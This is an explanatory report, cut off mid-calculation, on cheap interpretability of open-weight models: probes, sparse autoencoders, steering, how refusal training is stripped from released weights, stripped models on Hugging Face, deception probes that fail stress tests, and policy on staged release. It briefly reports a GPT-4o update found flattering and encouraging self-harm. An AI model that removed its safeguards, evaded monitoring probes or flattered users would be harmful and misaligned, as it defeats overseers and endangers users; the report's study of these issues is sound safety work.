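# Cheap interpretability on open-weight AI models: independent auditing and the removal of safeguards

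## Open weights, activations and the tools that read them

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In interpretability research, people record the numbers a model computes while it processes text and try to work out which patterns in them correspond to which concepts or behaviours. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, often at little expense, whereas only the developer and people it gives access to can do it with a closed one. Outside researchers can use these methods to audit a model for behaviour that its developer did not disclose or did not notice, but other people can use the same methods to remove the model's trained habit of refusing harmful requests.

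How much this matters depends partly on how good the open models are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones.

### What a developer publishes

A language model is a long series of arithmetic operations, and its weights are the numbers, set by training, that those operations use. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a typical release. The larger model has about 117 billion parameters, stored in a 60.8-gibibyte file. Training it took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, but it fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. The smaller model runs on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory.

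Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. It is therefore usually wrong to call these models "open source", as people often do. Someone who downloads the weights can examine everything the model computes but cannot see the data it learned from.

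People who don't download a model can use it through a chat application or an API, which lets other software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Researchers call this black-box access, because the user sees only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box access includes the internals. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, so customers can change its behaviour without seeing its parameters. Some interpretability research needs the parameters, which an API does not supply. Tse and colleagues add that testers who hold the weights can imitate an attacker more realistically, since they can use the same public tools as the attacker.

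Holding the weights also changes which safeguards apply. When a developer hosts a model, every request passes through its servers, so it can filter both requests and answers, keep logs, close accounts and fix faults for everyone at once. These safeguards are outside the model itself. A person who runs the model at home can choose whether to use the filters, and no one else sees the requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes disabling the filters as trivial. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) had already pointed out that anyone with the right technical background can write their own inference code, the program that feeds text through the model, and leave the filters out. OpenAI acknowledges that businesses building on gpt-oss will in some cases have to add their own safeguards to match the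 protections around its hosted products.

A developer that releases a model's weights also gives up the ability to recall it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded over three million times a month and which nobody could withdraw in the same way. A hosting site can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but the copies people have already downloaded remain. The only technical safeguards that bind a local user are therefore those built into the weights.

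### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers called a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations, and the running total passed between layers is the residual stream. In both gpt-oss models, the residual stream holds 2,880 numbers for every token, and the larger model updates them through 36 layers.

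Few of these numbers mean anything to a human reader on their own. Much of interpretability rests on the idea that concepts correspond to directions, which are patterns across the whole list of numbers that researchers treat as vectors. In a classic example from older language models, the vector for "woman" minus the vector for "man" behaves like a direction for gender. Adding it to the vector for "king" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

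Measuring how far an activation points along a direction takes only multiplication and addition. If a model's activations had two numbers instead of 2,880, the direction for a concept such as "this text is about the sea" might be (0.6, 0.8). We score an activation by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. The activation (5, 5) scores 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7, which means the text is strongly about the sea. The activation (4, −3) scores 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0, because it is at right angles to the sea direction. The same calculation works with 2,880 numbers.

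Researchers call the general claim the linear representation hypothesis, and it is only partly true. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that found directions for sentiment, truthfulness, political leaning and refusal. It also lists failures, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. Even where a direction exists, a researcher can miss it by looking for the wrong concept. One team trained a small model on the moves of the board game Othello and tried to read the board from its activations. Their accuracy was 62 to 75% when they tried to read whether a piece was black or white, and 99% when they tried to read whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a direction has a definite meaning only for a particular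 model, a particular place inside it, a particular definition of the concept and a particular set of test data. A direction that an auditor uses successfully in one model may therefore be useless in another.

### Probes

A probe turns the measurement into a yes-or-no test. In its basic form it is a weighted sum of the activations passed through a threshold:

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

flag the text if p > τ

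The x's are the model's activations. The w's and the constant b belong to the probe, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the two-number example, take w = (0.6, 0.8), b = −5 and a threshold τ of 0.5. The activation (5, 5) gives 7 − 5 = 2, which σ maps to about 0.88, so the probe flags it. The activation (4, −3) gives 0 − 5 = −5, which σ maps to less than 0.01, so the probe does not flag it. For a passage of many tokens, the simplest probes average the weighted sums across all the tokens.

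Building a probe requires labelled examples. To detect harmful intent, for instance, a researcher collects one set of harmful requests and one of harmless requests, runs both through the model, saves the activations, and uses a standard fitting procedure to choose the w's and b that best separate the two sets. The model itself does not change. Running the probe afterwards takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best ones, which were more elaborate than the formula above, did about as well as a full language model given the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Existing designs trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and the team's improvements did little to stop attackers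 who adapted to the probe.

A harder problem is knowing what a probe has learned. A probe picks up whatever separates its two sets of training examples, which may not be the property its builder had in mind. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes for truth, lying or deception on data where truth was separated from the features that usually accompany it. In one test, the model received a sum and an instruction to answer in square brackets, and then the right answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. A probe that had learned to detect obedience would classify the wrong answer as truthful. All eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. The team then trained a ninth probe on examples chosen to break such coincidences, and it passed all three, which suggests that the training data largely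 caused the failures. Still, a high score on examples similar to the training data is weak evidence that a "deception probe" detects deception.

### Feature dictionaries

A probe finds only what its builder thought to look for. A feature dictionary is an attempt to list a model's directions without deciding in advance what they represent. Researchers usually build one with a sparse autoencoder.

Sparse autoencoders are needed because a language model has to represent far more concepts than its activations have dimensions. A space of 2,880 dimensions, for example, has room for only 2,880 directions at right angles to one another. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked from the hypothesis that models represent the extra concepts by letting directions overlap slightly, which does little harm as long as only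 a few are in use at any moment. Researchers call this superposition. If the hypothesis holds, researchers should be able to recover the directions by searching for a large set of vectors from which any given activation can be rebuilt using only a few.

A sparse autoencoder does that search with two small calculations. In the version that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, used, with the symbols simplified, they are:

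encoder: f = σ(Ex + b)

decoder: x̂ = Df + c

The encoder takes an activation x and produces a much longer list f, with one entry for each feature in the dictionary. The function σ here is a different one from the probe's: it sets every entry below a learned cut-off to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activation from the entries that survive. Each column of the table D is one direction, so x̂ is a sum of a few directions, each scaled by its entry in f, plus a constant c. Training adjusts all the numbers to make the following loss as small as possible:

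loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the number of active features multiplied by a penalty λ. A larger λ gives shorter, more readable lists of features but a poorer reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues penalised the total size of the entries instead of their number, to similar effect. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) examined dictionaries in which fewer than 60 features were active at a time, though some dictionaries had 131,000. Training a full set is expensive, so published collections such as Gemma Scope and Qwen-Scope matter to outsiders.

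Training produces a numbered list of unnamed features. To name a feature, researchers gather passages on which it is active and ask a language model what they have in common. They then test the description by having a language model predict, from the description alone, where else the feature will be active. The results vary a good deal. Among the first five features in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, worse than no description. Some features are easier to understand from their effects on the model's output than from the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one with no simple pattern in the text that activated it, but which made the model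 produce words related to reputation. A feature's name is best read as a guess whose accuracy has been scored, so for an auditor, the label "deception" is a reason to investigate further.

Audits often use two relatives of the sparse autoencoder, the transcoder and the crosscoder. A transcoder learns to imitate what one component of the model does to its input, so that researchers can trace how earlier features give rise to later ones (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). A crosscoder learns a single dictionary of features for two models at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used crosscoders in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* to look for features that one model has and the other lacks.

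### Steering

Everything so far reads the model and leaves it alone. Steering changes what the model does while it runs, by adding a direction to its activations or taking one away. In the notation of *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), the whole operation is one addition:

h̃ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v the direction and α the strength of the push. For example, the activation (4, −3) scores 0 along the sea direction. Adding 5 times (0.6, 0.8) gives (7, 1), which scores 5. The remaining layers work from the altered activation, and the output shifts towards the sea. A negative α pushes the other way. A common way to find v is to run contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", through the model and subtract one set of activations from the other. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) traces this approach through several methods. A feature from a dictionary can also serve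 as v. In a well-known demonstration, researchers at Anthropic increased the strength of a Golden Gate Bridge feature in their model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to mention the bridge in answers where it didn't belong.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites repeated findings that steering is fragile and very sensitive to strength, and that one fixed setting often works badly across varied inputs. Steering is still useful for checking what a probe finds. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a property, but not that the model uses it. If steering along the same direction changes the model's behaviour in the expected way, the case for a causal role is much stronger.

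Steering changes a model's behavior only while it is running, because it leaves the weights as they were. Fine-tuning and direct editing alter the weights themselves, so the change remains, and whoever makes it can save and share the new version. An open-weight release permits all three methods, since anyone who can read the weights can also overwrite them.

### Refusal as a trained behaviour

Developers generally build a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text and acquires most of its knowledge. OpenAI pretrained the gpt-oss models on trillions of tokens, with an emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model responds. At this stage, OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to refuse a wide range of requests, including requests for illicit advice.

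Fine-tuning usually leaves in place what a model learned in pretraining. Refusal training, for example, rewards a model for declining certain kinds of request but doesn't check whether it could have answered, so nothing pushes the model to forget. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that removing it afterwards is difficult. Jain and colleagues (2023) wrote that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities, which creates the illusion that the capabilities themselves have changed. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens by quoting this passage.

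Refusals are easy to remove, which supports this account. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews experiments in which fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training, whether the data was a few adversarial examples or harmless material not chosen for that purpose. A few examples are far too little to teach a model a technical subject, so any expertise it shows afterwards must have been there already. The paper also reports that researchers have removed safety training from a closed model through the developer's fine-tuning service, though with public weights removal is far cheaper and no one can reverse it.

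The exception is knowledge the model never acquired. OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss. Where such a filter works, removing the model's refusals does not uncover that knowledge.

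## Three views of cheap access to model internals

Hardly anyone disputes that the same methods help both auditors and people who want to remove a model's refusals. People disagree over which use matters more, and over what developers, hosting sites and governments should do about it. Some regard open internals as a public good. Others think a model with removable safeguards is too dangerous to release openly, because nobody can recall it afterwards. A third group sees an engineering problem, and wants developers to make safeguards hard to remove or to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Few people hold any of these views in pure form, and some of the organisations below hold parts of two.

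### Open internals as a public good

The developer of a closed model largely decides what outsiders learn about it, but other people can check for themselves once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues write that researchers, regulators and civil society groups can then look for discrepancies between a developer's claims and the model's behaviour, and that a second team can repeat an experiment to see whether a safety result holds. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a system close to the frontier. They also warn that keeping some models closed might hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power.

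Publishing weights doesn't remove every obstacle to independent testing. Casper and colleagues note that some major open-weight developers do not consistently offer a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test a model in good faith. Some have terms against such testing.

Google DeepMind, which publishes the weights of its Gemma 3 models, has also released interpretability tools for them. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) is a collection of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of every model in the family. The company says researchers need tools that work on larger models because some behaviours appear only there. It wants outsiders to use the collection to audit AI agents and to develop defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. It also hopes they will compare a model's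 written reasoning with what is happening inside it.

The collection includes tools for the chat versions of Gemma 3, and Google DeepMind suggests using them to study refusal, among other behaviours. The company does not mention in its announcement that such studies could also help people remove the refusals.

Businesses that run AI agents, models that take actions such as sending emails or changing files, have a more practical reason to want access to a model's internals. Most monitoring of agents relies on the model's text, actions and written reasoning, but models sometimes leave important things out of that reasoning. Their activations can carry signs of a risky action before the agent takes it. A company with an open-weight model can attach a probe that reads these activations and scores each action in advance, and then allow the action, block it or refer it to a person. A customer of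 a closed model has to rely on the provider's monitoring, and may still bear the loss if the agent does damage.

Advocates of this kind of monitoring want companies to add it to their existing controls. They don't claim that today's probes would catch a deceptive agent, and that caution is sensible because von Klinski and colleagues found faults in all eight published lie-detection probes they tested.

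The industry's case is broader. In July 2026, 25 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signers argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also say that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but respond that protections should be based on demonstrated harms, not on the assumption that closed systems are safer. They ask governments to give researchers and startups more access to computing power, to pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid premature restrictions.

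The signers have an obvious interest in the outcome. All the model developers among them already publish weights, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* points out. Their interest doesn't make them wrong, but their main analogy, with open-source software, is weaker than they suggest. A programmer can read source code and see what it does, whereas a model's weights are billions of numbers, and the tools for interpreting them are partial and sometimes misleading. Programmers can also usually fix a bug once they find it, but researchers have known for years that a model's refusals are easy to remove and still have no fix that reliably holds. Tse and colleagues support openness, but they add that it improves oversight only if somebody has the skill to inspect the model and somebody acts on what the inspection finds.

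### Removable safeguards on a release that nobody can recall

People who worry most about open weights point out that nobody can recall them once they are released, and that any number of people can use a model that one person has tampered with.

Tse and colleagues make the second point by sorting potential misusers into four groups. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model on one machine. Professional teams can retrain it fully, and a few well-resourced actors have money and computing power comparable to those of the model's original developer. A release reaches all four groups on the same day, and the groups can supply one another. For example, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result, which ordinary users can then download and run without understanding how the team did it.

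This already happens on a large scale. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, told Stokel-Walker that such models were "certainly problematic". CrowdStrike is also one of the industry letter's 25 signers.

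The argument is most concrete in counter-terrorism. Sceptics there have observed that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt, and they infer that AI will change less than people fear. Opponents of irreversible release accept the observation but reply that a model on a private computer has all three qualities once someone else has removed its safeguards. It also requires no account, and no company can cut off the user.

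A common objection is that the dangerous information is already on the internet. The reply is that a model can also correct a user's mistakes, answer follow-up questions and encourage someone who is wavering, and that small amounts of help may add up over a long conversation. There is little evidence on how much they add up to. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add to the risk from closed ones. Tse and colleagues' general rule is that a release adds very little risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

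The size of the best models offers some protection against misuse, because the largest need far more hardware than an individual owns. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. That protection lasts only until someone with enough hardware sells access to a model with its safeguards removed.

Those who make this case in counter-terrorism want developers to try to remove the safeguards from their own models before release and publish the results. They say a developer should limit or cancel the release if the refusals can be removed and the model is highly capable. They also want terrorist misuse tested as a separate category, because developers tend to assume that tests for cyberattacks and chemical weapons cover it. These tests should measure how readily a model complies separately from how good its answers are, since a model that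 complies readily but answers badly needs a different remedy from one that gives expert answers after little persuasion.

They would also place duties on hosting sites, which distribute the weights, and on inference providers, which use their own computers to run models for customers. An inference provider, for instance, would have to make reasonable checks on customers who run stripped models at scale.

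The same people do not want to ban open weights. They defend open models on grounds of cost, privacy and national independence, and they expect much of AI's future to depend on them. They object that developers publish very capable models without finding out how easily the safeguards can be removed, and that hardly anyone pays for research into making safeguards hard to remove.

Duties on hosting sites would be hard to carry out well. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many others in place. Casper and colleagues describe platforms struggling to find rule-breaking models among the thousands they host. Tse and colleagues say that the restrictions in a model's licence often disappear when somebody uploads a modified copy. A ban on every stripped model would also affect safety research, because developers make such versions themselves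 to find out what a model can do without its refusals. An inference provider is better placed to act, since it knows its customers and runs the model for them, but it has no influence over people who run models on their own machines.

### Safeguards as an engineering problem

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. Developers can hope to influence only how much effort that takes. Nearly anyone can remove the safeguards if it takes an afternoon and a few dollars, but far fewer people can if it takes scarce data, expert staff and a large computing budget, and those who can may have less need of the model.

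On this view, the weakness of current safeguards is a reason to do more research, and Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems to work on. Some concern how to filter a model's training data, train safeguards that resist tampering, and test those safeguards against a determined attacker. Others concern the model's release and spread, such as how to widen access in stages and how to trace a modified copy to its original model.

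They acknowledge that an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to defeat even a safeguard that survives thousands of steps of fine-tuning. They add that it is unclear whether the need to find suitable training data would hold attackers back, and that private companies have limited reason to pay for the work because the research is risky and a successful safeguard would still be imperfect.

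The framework by Tse and colleagues turns this approach into a procedure for deciding whether to release a model. It asks a developer to judge four things:

- the settings in which people will use the model;
- the people who might misuse it;
- what it could do in the hands of a capable attacker who has removed its safeguards;
- how well society can absorb the harm.

A release becomes unacceptable when the first three factors together outweigh the fourth. The same model might therefore be acceptable only in countries where companies that make custom DNA screen every order for dangerous sequences. An open model should also count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because its developer can't rely on monitoring or account bans.

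The result places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights with ordinary precautions. In the yellow zone, it should restrict access or widen it gradually. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. Before deciding, the developer should simulate tampering and give auditors full access to the weights and activations. Tse and colleagues consider it necessary to run worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning, in which testers train the model to be as dangerous as they can make it.

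The framework's weak point is that it depends on developers' judgement. It has no common scale for the four factors, and Tse and colleagues recommend weighing them holistically, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. Tse and colleagues accept this and expect developers to differ according to how much risk they will tolerate.

Their example of good practice is GLM-5.3, released in 2026 by Z.AI, the framework's co-author. Vetted security partners tested it first in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

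Thinking Machines, an American developer, released two open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, and then in July 2026 published *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which describes a similar approach. The company proposes to choose at each step the most open option that the evidence supports. Defenders would get access first so that they could patch their systems. Vetted users could then fine-tune the model on the company's servers, and vetted safety researchers could study its internals. The public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in this arrangement because it sells the kind of fine-tuning service it recommends as an intermediate stage. The reasoning still holds, since the developer keeps the controls that come with hosting until it publishes the weights.

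Staged access has a drawback for people who value openness, because the developer again chooses who may examine a model's internals. Thinking Machines itself makes the best argument for wider access when it points out that researchers know how shallow refusal training is only because they could study open weights directly.

Thinking Machines also proposes leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data. It hypothesizes that some dangerous abilities depend on specific facts. In biology, for example, they require knowledge of particular protocols, reagents and experimental results, which a model learns from specific documents and could not easily work out by reasoning. A developer could remove those documents and leave the model's other abilities intact. The company calls this an open research question, because a model that reasons well enough might reconstruct the missing facts.

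Other proposals combine the engineering view with tighter control of releases. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) criticises treating openness as a goal in itself when nobody has shown that a release is safe, and recommends a tiered approach. In *Can open weight models ever be safe*, the Centre for Future Generations proposes stricter conditions for more advanced systems and says some weights might eventually be limited to verified users.

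### The tests that developers have published

Critics and engineers both want developers to test their models against tampering before release and publish the results, but very few do. Casper and colleagues read the technical documents for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025, each from a different organisation. Six mentioned some effort to select safer training data, often in only a few sentences. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages, or any method for tracing modified copies. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, for gpt-oss. The documents for Z.AI's earlier model GLM-4.5 mentioned none of these measures, so the company's later framework is a considerable change.

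Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may have taken a precaution without writing it down, so these figures measure disclosure rather than safety work. But an unpublished test is of little use to an outsider deciding whether to trust a model.

Thinking Machines has since published a second example. It fine-tuned versions of both Inkling models to comply with harmful requests and tested them on tasks related to cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The altered models performed about as well as other open-weight models, and the company concluded that releasing the originals was unlikely to add material risk. It also gave four outside organisations early access to run their own tests.

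OpenAI and Thinking Machines have both published such tests, so the claim by some critics that no major developer has done so is too strong. But neither test fully answers the critics' question. Both measured what the models could do after tampering. Thinking Machines assumed the refusals would be removed, which is realistic, but its test therefore doesn't measure how much effort removal takes. A developer that wanted to show its safeguards had improved would also need to report that effort.

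Thinking Machines compared its models with open-weight models that people could already download, which makes sense for a single release. But if every developer does this, each release can look harmless compared with the one before it while the total risk rises. Tse and colleagues warn of this problem and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

### What the law requires in late 2026

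The European Union's AI Act is binding. It excuses developers of openly licensed general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless the models pose systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable ones. According to Tse and colleagues, developers of systemic-risk models must, under the Act's Code of Practice, evaluate and adversarially test them, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity protections, whether or not the weights are open.

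The European rules also treat anyone who significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk as its provider, with a provider's duties. In principle that could include someone who removes a powerful model's safeguards, but the rule will be difficult to enforce against an anonymous uploader. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model for harmful purposes.

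In the United States, federal review before release is voluntary. In an executive order of June 2026, President Trump asked developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, the order expressly does not authorise a licensing requirement for new models.

The review's initial framework, which officials showed to companies in August, covered only closed models and stated that nothing in it should restrict open-weight models after release, according to sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that a voluntary framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", leading open models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and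 Alibaba.

The policy may have changed within days. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing *Wired*, described plans to include open models once they reached frontier capability. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the text, outsiders cannot confirm whether the review now covers open models.

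The newest American commitments are more about companies than individual model releases. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. At least four of the six, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, have published the weights of some of their models.

According to Tse and colleagues, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards has recommended that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, tell users what risks and responsibilities come with a downloaded model, and state which uses are prohibited.

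### Five questions of fact

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much weight to give to scientific freedom or to a small chance of a very large harm. Much of it, however, depends on questions that researchers can investigate:

1. What does it cost to look inside an open model? Public oversight is much stronger if a university group or a small charity can afford a serious inspection.
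2. What have outside auditors found with the weights in hand? The case for openness needs discoveries that outsiders could not have made, or could not have made as easily, through an API.
3. How well does refusal removal work? The danger is greatest if a stripped model answers harmful requests and keeps its abilities, and smaller if the editing damages it.
4. Does interpretability give attackers anything that ordinary retraining does not? If it adds little, keeping interpretability research secret would protect very little while depriving auditors of useful tools.
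5. Can developers build safeguards that survive publication? They might train refusals that withstand edits, or leave dangerous knowledge out of the model altogether.

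## What it costs to look inside an open model

The cost of inspecting an open model depends mostly on whether the inspector already knows what to look for. Checking for one known behaviour takes a single probe or direction, which costs almost nothing to compute. To find behaviour that nobody has described, the inspector needs a feature dictionary. Each dictionary covers one place inside one model, so a thorough search needs at least one for every layer.

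Inspection has therefore become much cheaper mainly for outsiders who need dictionaries, because for some popular models they can now download a full set instead of training one. Probes didn't contribute to this saving because they were always cheap. Training a full set of dictionaries is still expensive, and developers pay for nearly all of them.

### Who pays for full sets

Google DeepMind released the first large public set of dictionaries, Gemma Scope, in July 2024. It covers two models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 dictionaries with over 30 million features in total, though they expect many of these to overlap. The work took about 15% as much computing as training the 9-billion-parameter model. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, roughly a million times the size of English Wikipedia.

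Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 and covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data to build it, five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope. The interpretability tools it trained have over a trillion parameters in total, more than 30 times as many as the largest Gemma 3 model.

One reason for the size is that nobody knows in advance how many features a dictionary should have, or how few should be active at once. The team therefore trained dictionaries with about 16,000 and 262,000 features, each at two levels of sparsity. It did this at three places in every layer, for a total of 12 dictionaries per layer, not counting the transcoders. It then fine-tuned a second version of everything for the chat models.

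Tools that read several layers together cost even more. They are useful because a model can spread one concept over several layers, so a dictionary for a single layer captures only part of it. But a tool that reads every layer at once needs connections between every pair of layers, so doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples its size. Google DeepMind trained all-layer transcoders only for its two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Its technical paper describes full, high-quality sets as still costly compared with probes and steering.

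*Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes Alibaba's set, which has 14 groups of dictionaries for seven models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. Each group has one dictionary for every layer of its model, for a total of 544. Alibaba reduced the work by reading only the residual stream, whereas Google DeepMind read three places per layer.

A second project with Alibaba staff was limited by its budget. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 14 data-centre processors to train dictionaries for three chat models. They covered every layer of the two smaller models but only the first nine of 36 layers in the largest, which has 8 billion parameters. They say such training is expensive and the supply of public dictionaries is limited.

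People other than the models' developers also train dictionaries. The Hugging Face collection *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, for example, has one for each of the 64 layers of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. It is much narrower than the developers' sets. Its maker trained each dictionary on 110 million tokens of programming text, whereas He and colleagues used at least 5 billion tokens of general text. The last stage of training on code also made the dictionaries worse at rebuilding the model's written reasoning, which an auditor would probably want to examine.

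### What outsiders save by reusing them

A project at Tsinghua University shows how much a public set is worth. Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Teach the Way It Thinks*, wanted to use dictionaries to choose maths problems for training a model. No public dictionaries for Qwen models existed when they began, so they trained two of their own:

- For one layer of Qwen3-1.7B, they ran four of Nvidia's A100 processors for about 29 hours, or 116 GPU-hours.
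- For one layer of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they ran eight A100s for about 44 hours, or 352 GPU-hours.

The run for the smaller model took three times as many GPU-hours as the run for the larger one. Both runs used the same text and the same number of features per activation dimension, so those factors don't explain the difference. GPU-hours from one project are at best a rough guide to what the next will need.

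Using a dictionary took far less compute than training it. Jing and colleagues ran a finished one over all 103,022 maths problems in about one GPU-hour. They point out that later projects like this can start from Qwen-Scope and skip the training.

*Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists A100 rentals at $1.35 to $1.38 an hour in October 2026. At those rates, the two dictionaries would cost about $160 and $480 to train, and the pass over the maths problems would cost less than $2.

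Cheaper hardware does not explain the saving, at least not recently. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the faster H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53. By late November the H100's price was rising, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Mills also records a 10% price increase in September for the L40S, a cheaper card.

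The saving depends on having a dictionary that fits the model. Auditors can usually reuse or adapt a model's dictionary for its close relatives. Google DeepMind made its chat-model dictionaries by briefly retraining those for the original models, and cites earlier results that most features carry over. Alibaba's instructions for Qwen-Scope show how to use a base model's dictionary to analyse the chat version. An auditor who suspects that someone has tampered with a model that has a dictionary can therefore often start from the existing dictionary.

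Somebody has to train dictionaries for each new generation of models. Qwen-Scope only goes up to Qwen3.5, but Alibaba has since released Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8. Outsiders also depend on developers' interest, which may not last. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has made basic research on these tools a lower priority, though it hopes others will find the set useful.

### A worked estimate for one layer

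If a model has no public dictionary, an outsider can train one for a single layer and can estimate the cost from the model's size. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, has 27 billion parameters and 64 layers, and each layer passes on 5,120 numbers for every token. Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b*, a catalogue of dictionaries for the model, lists 81,920 features for each layer.

Suppose the outsider trains a dictionary of the same size on 500 million tokens. That is more than hobbyists tend to use and about a tenth of the smallest amount He and colleagues used.

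The first job is to run the model over the text and collect its activations. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition:

2 × 27 billion × 500 million = 2.7 × 10¹⁹ operations

The second job is to train the dictionary. Its encoder and decoder each have 5,120 × 81,920 parameters, or about 839 million together. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to compute the output and four to work out how to adjust the parameters:

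6 × 839 million × 500 million = 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations

Running the model takes about ten times as much computation as training the dictionary. The two steps together need about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the usual precision. If the software achieves 40% of that, the job takes about 20 hours and costs $56 at the October transaction price, or $72 at the median advertised price.

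A probe needs much less text. With 500 labelled examples of 50 tokens each, the model reads 25,000 tokens:

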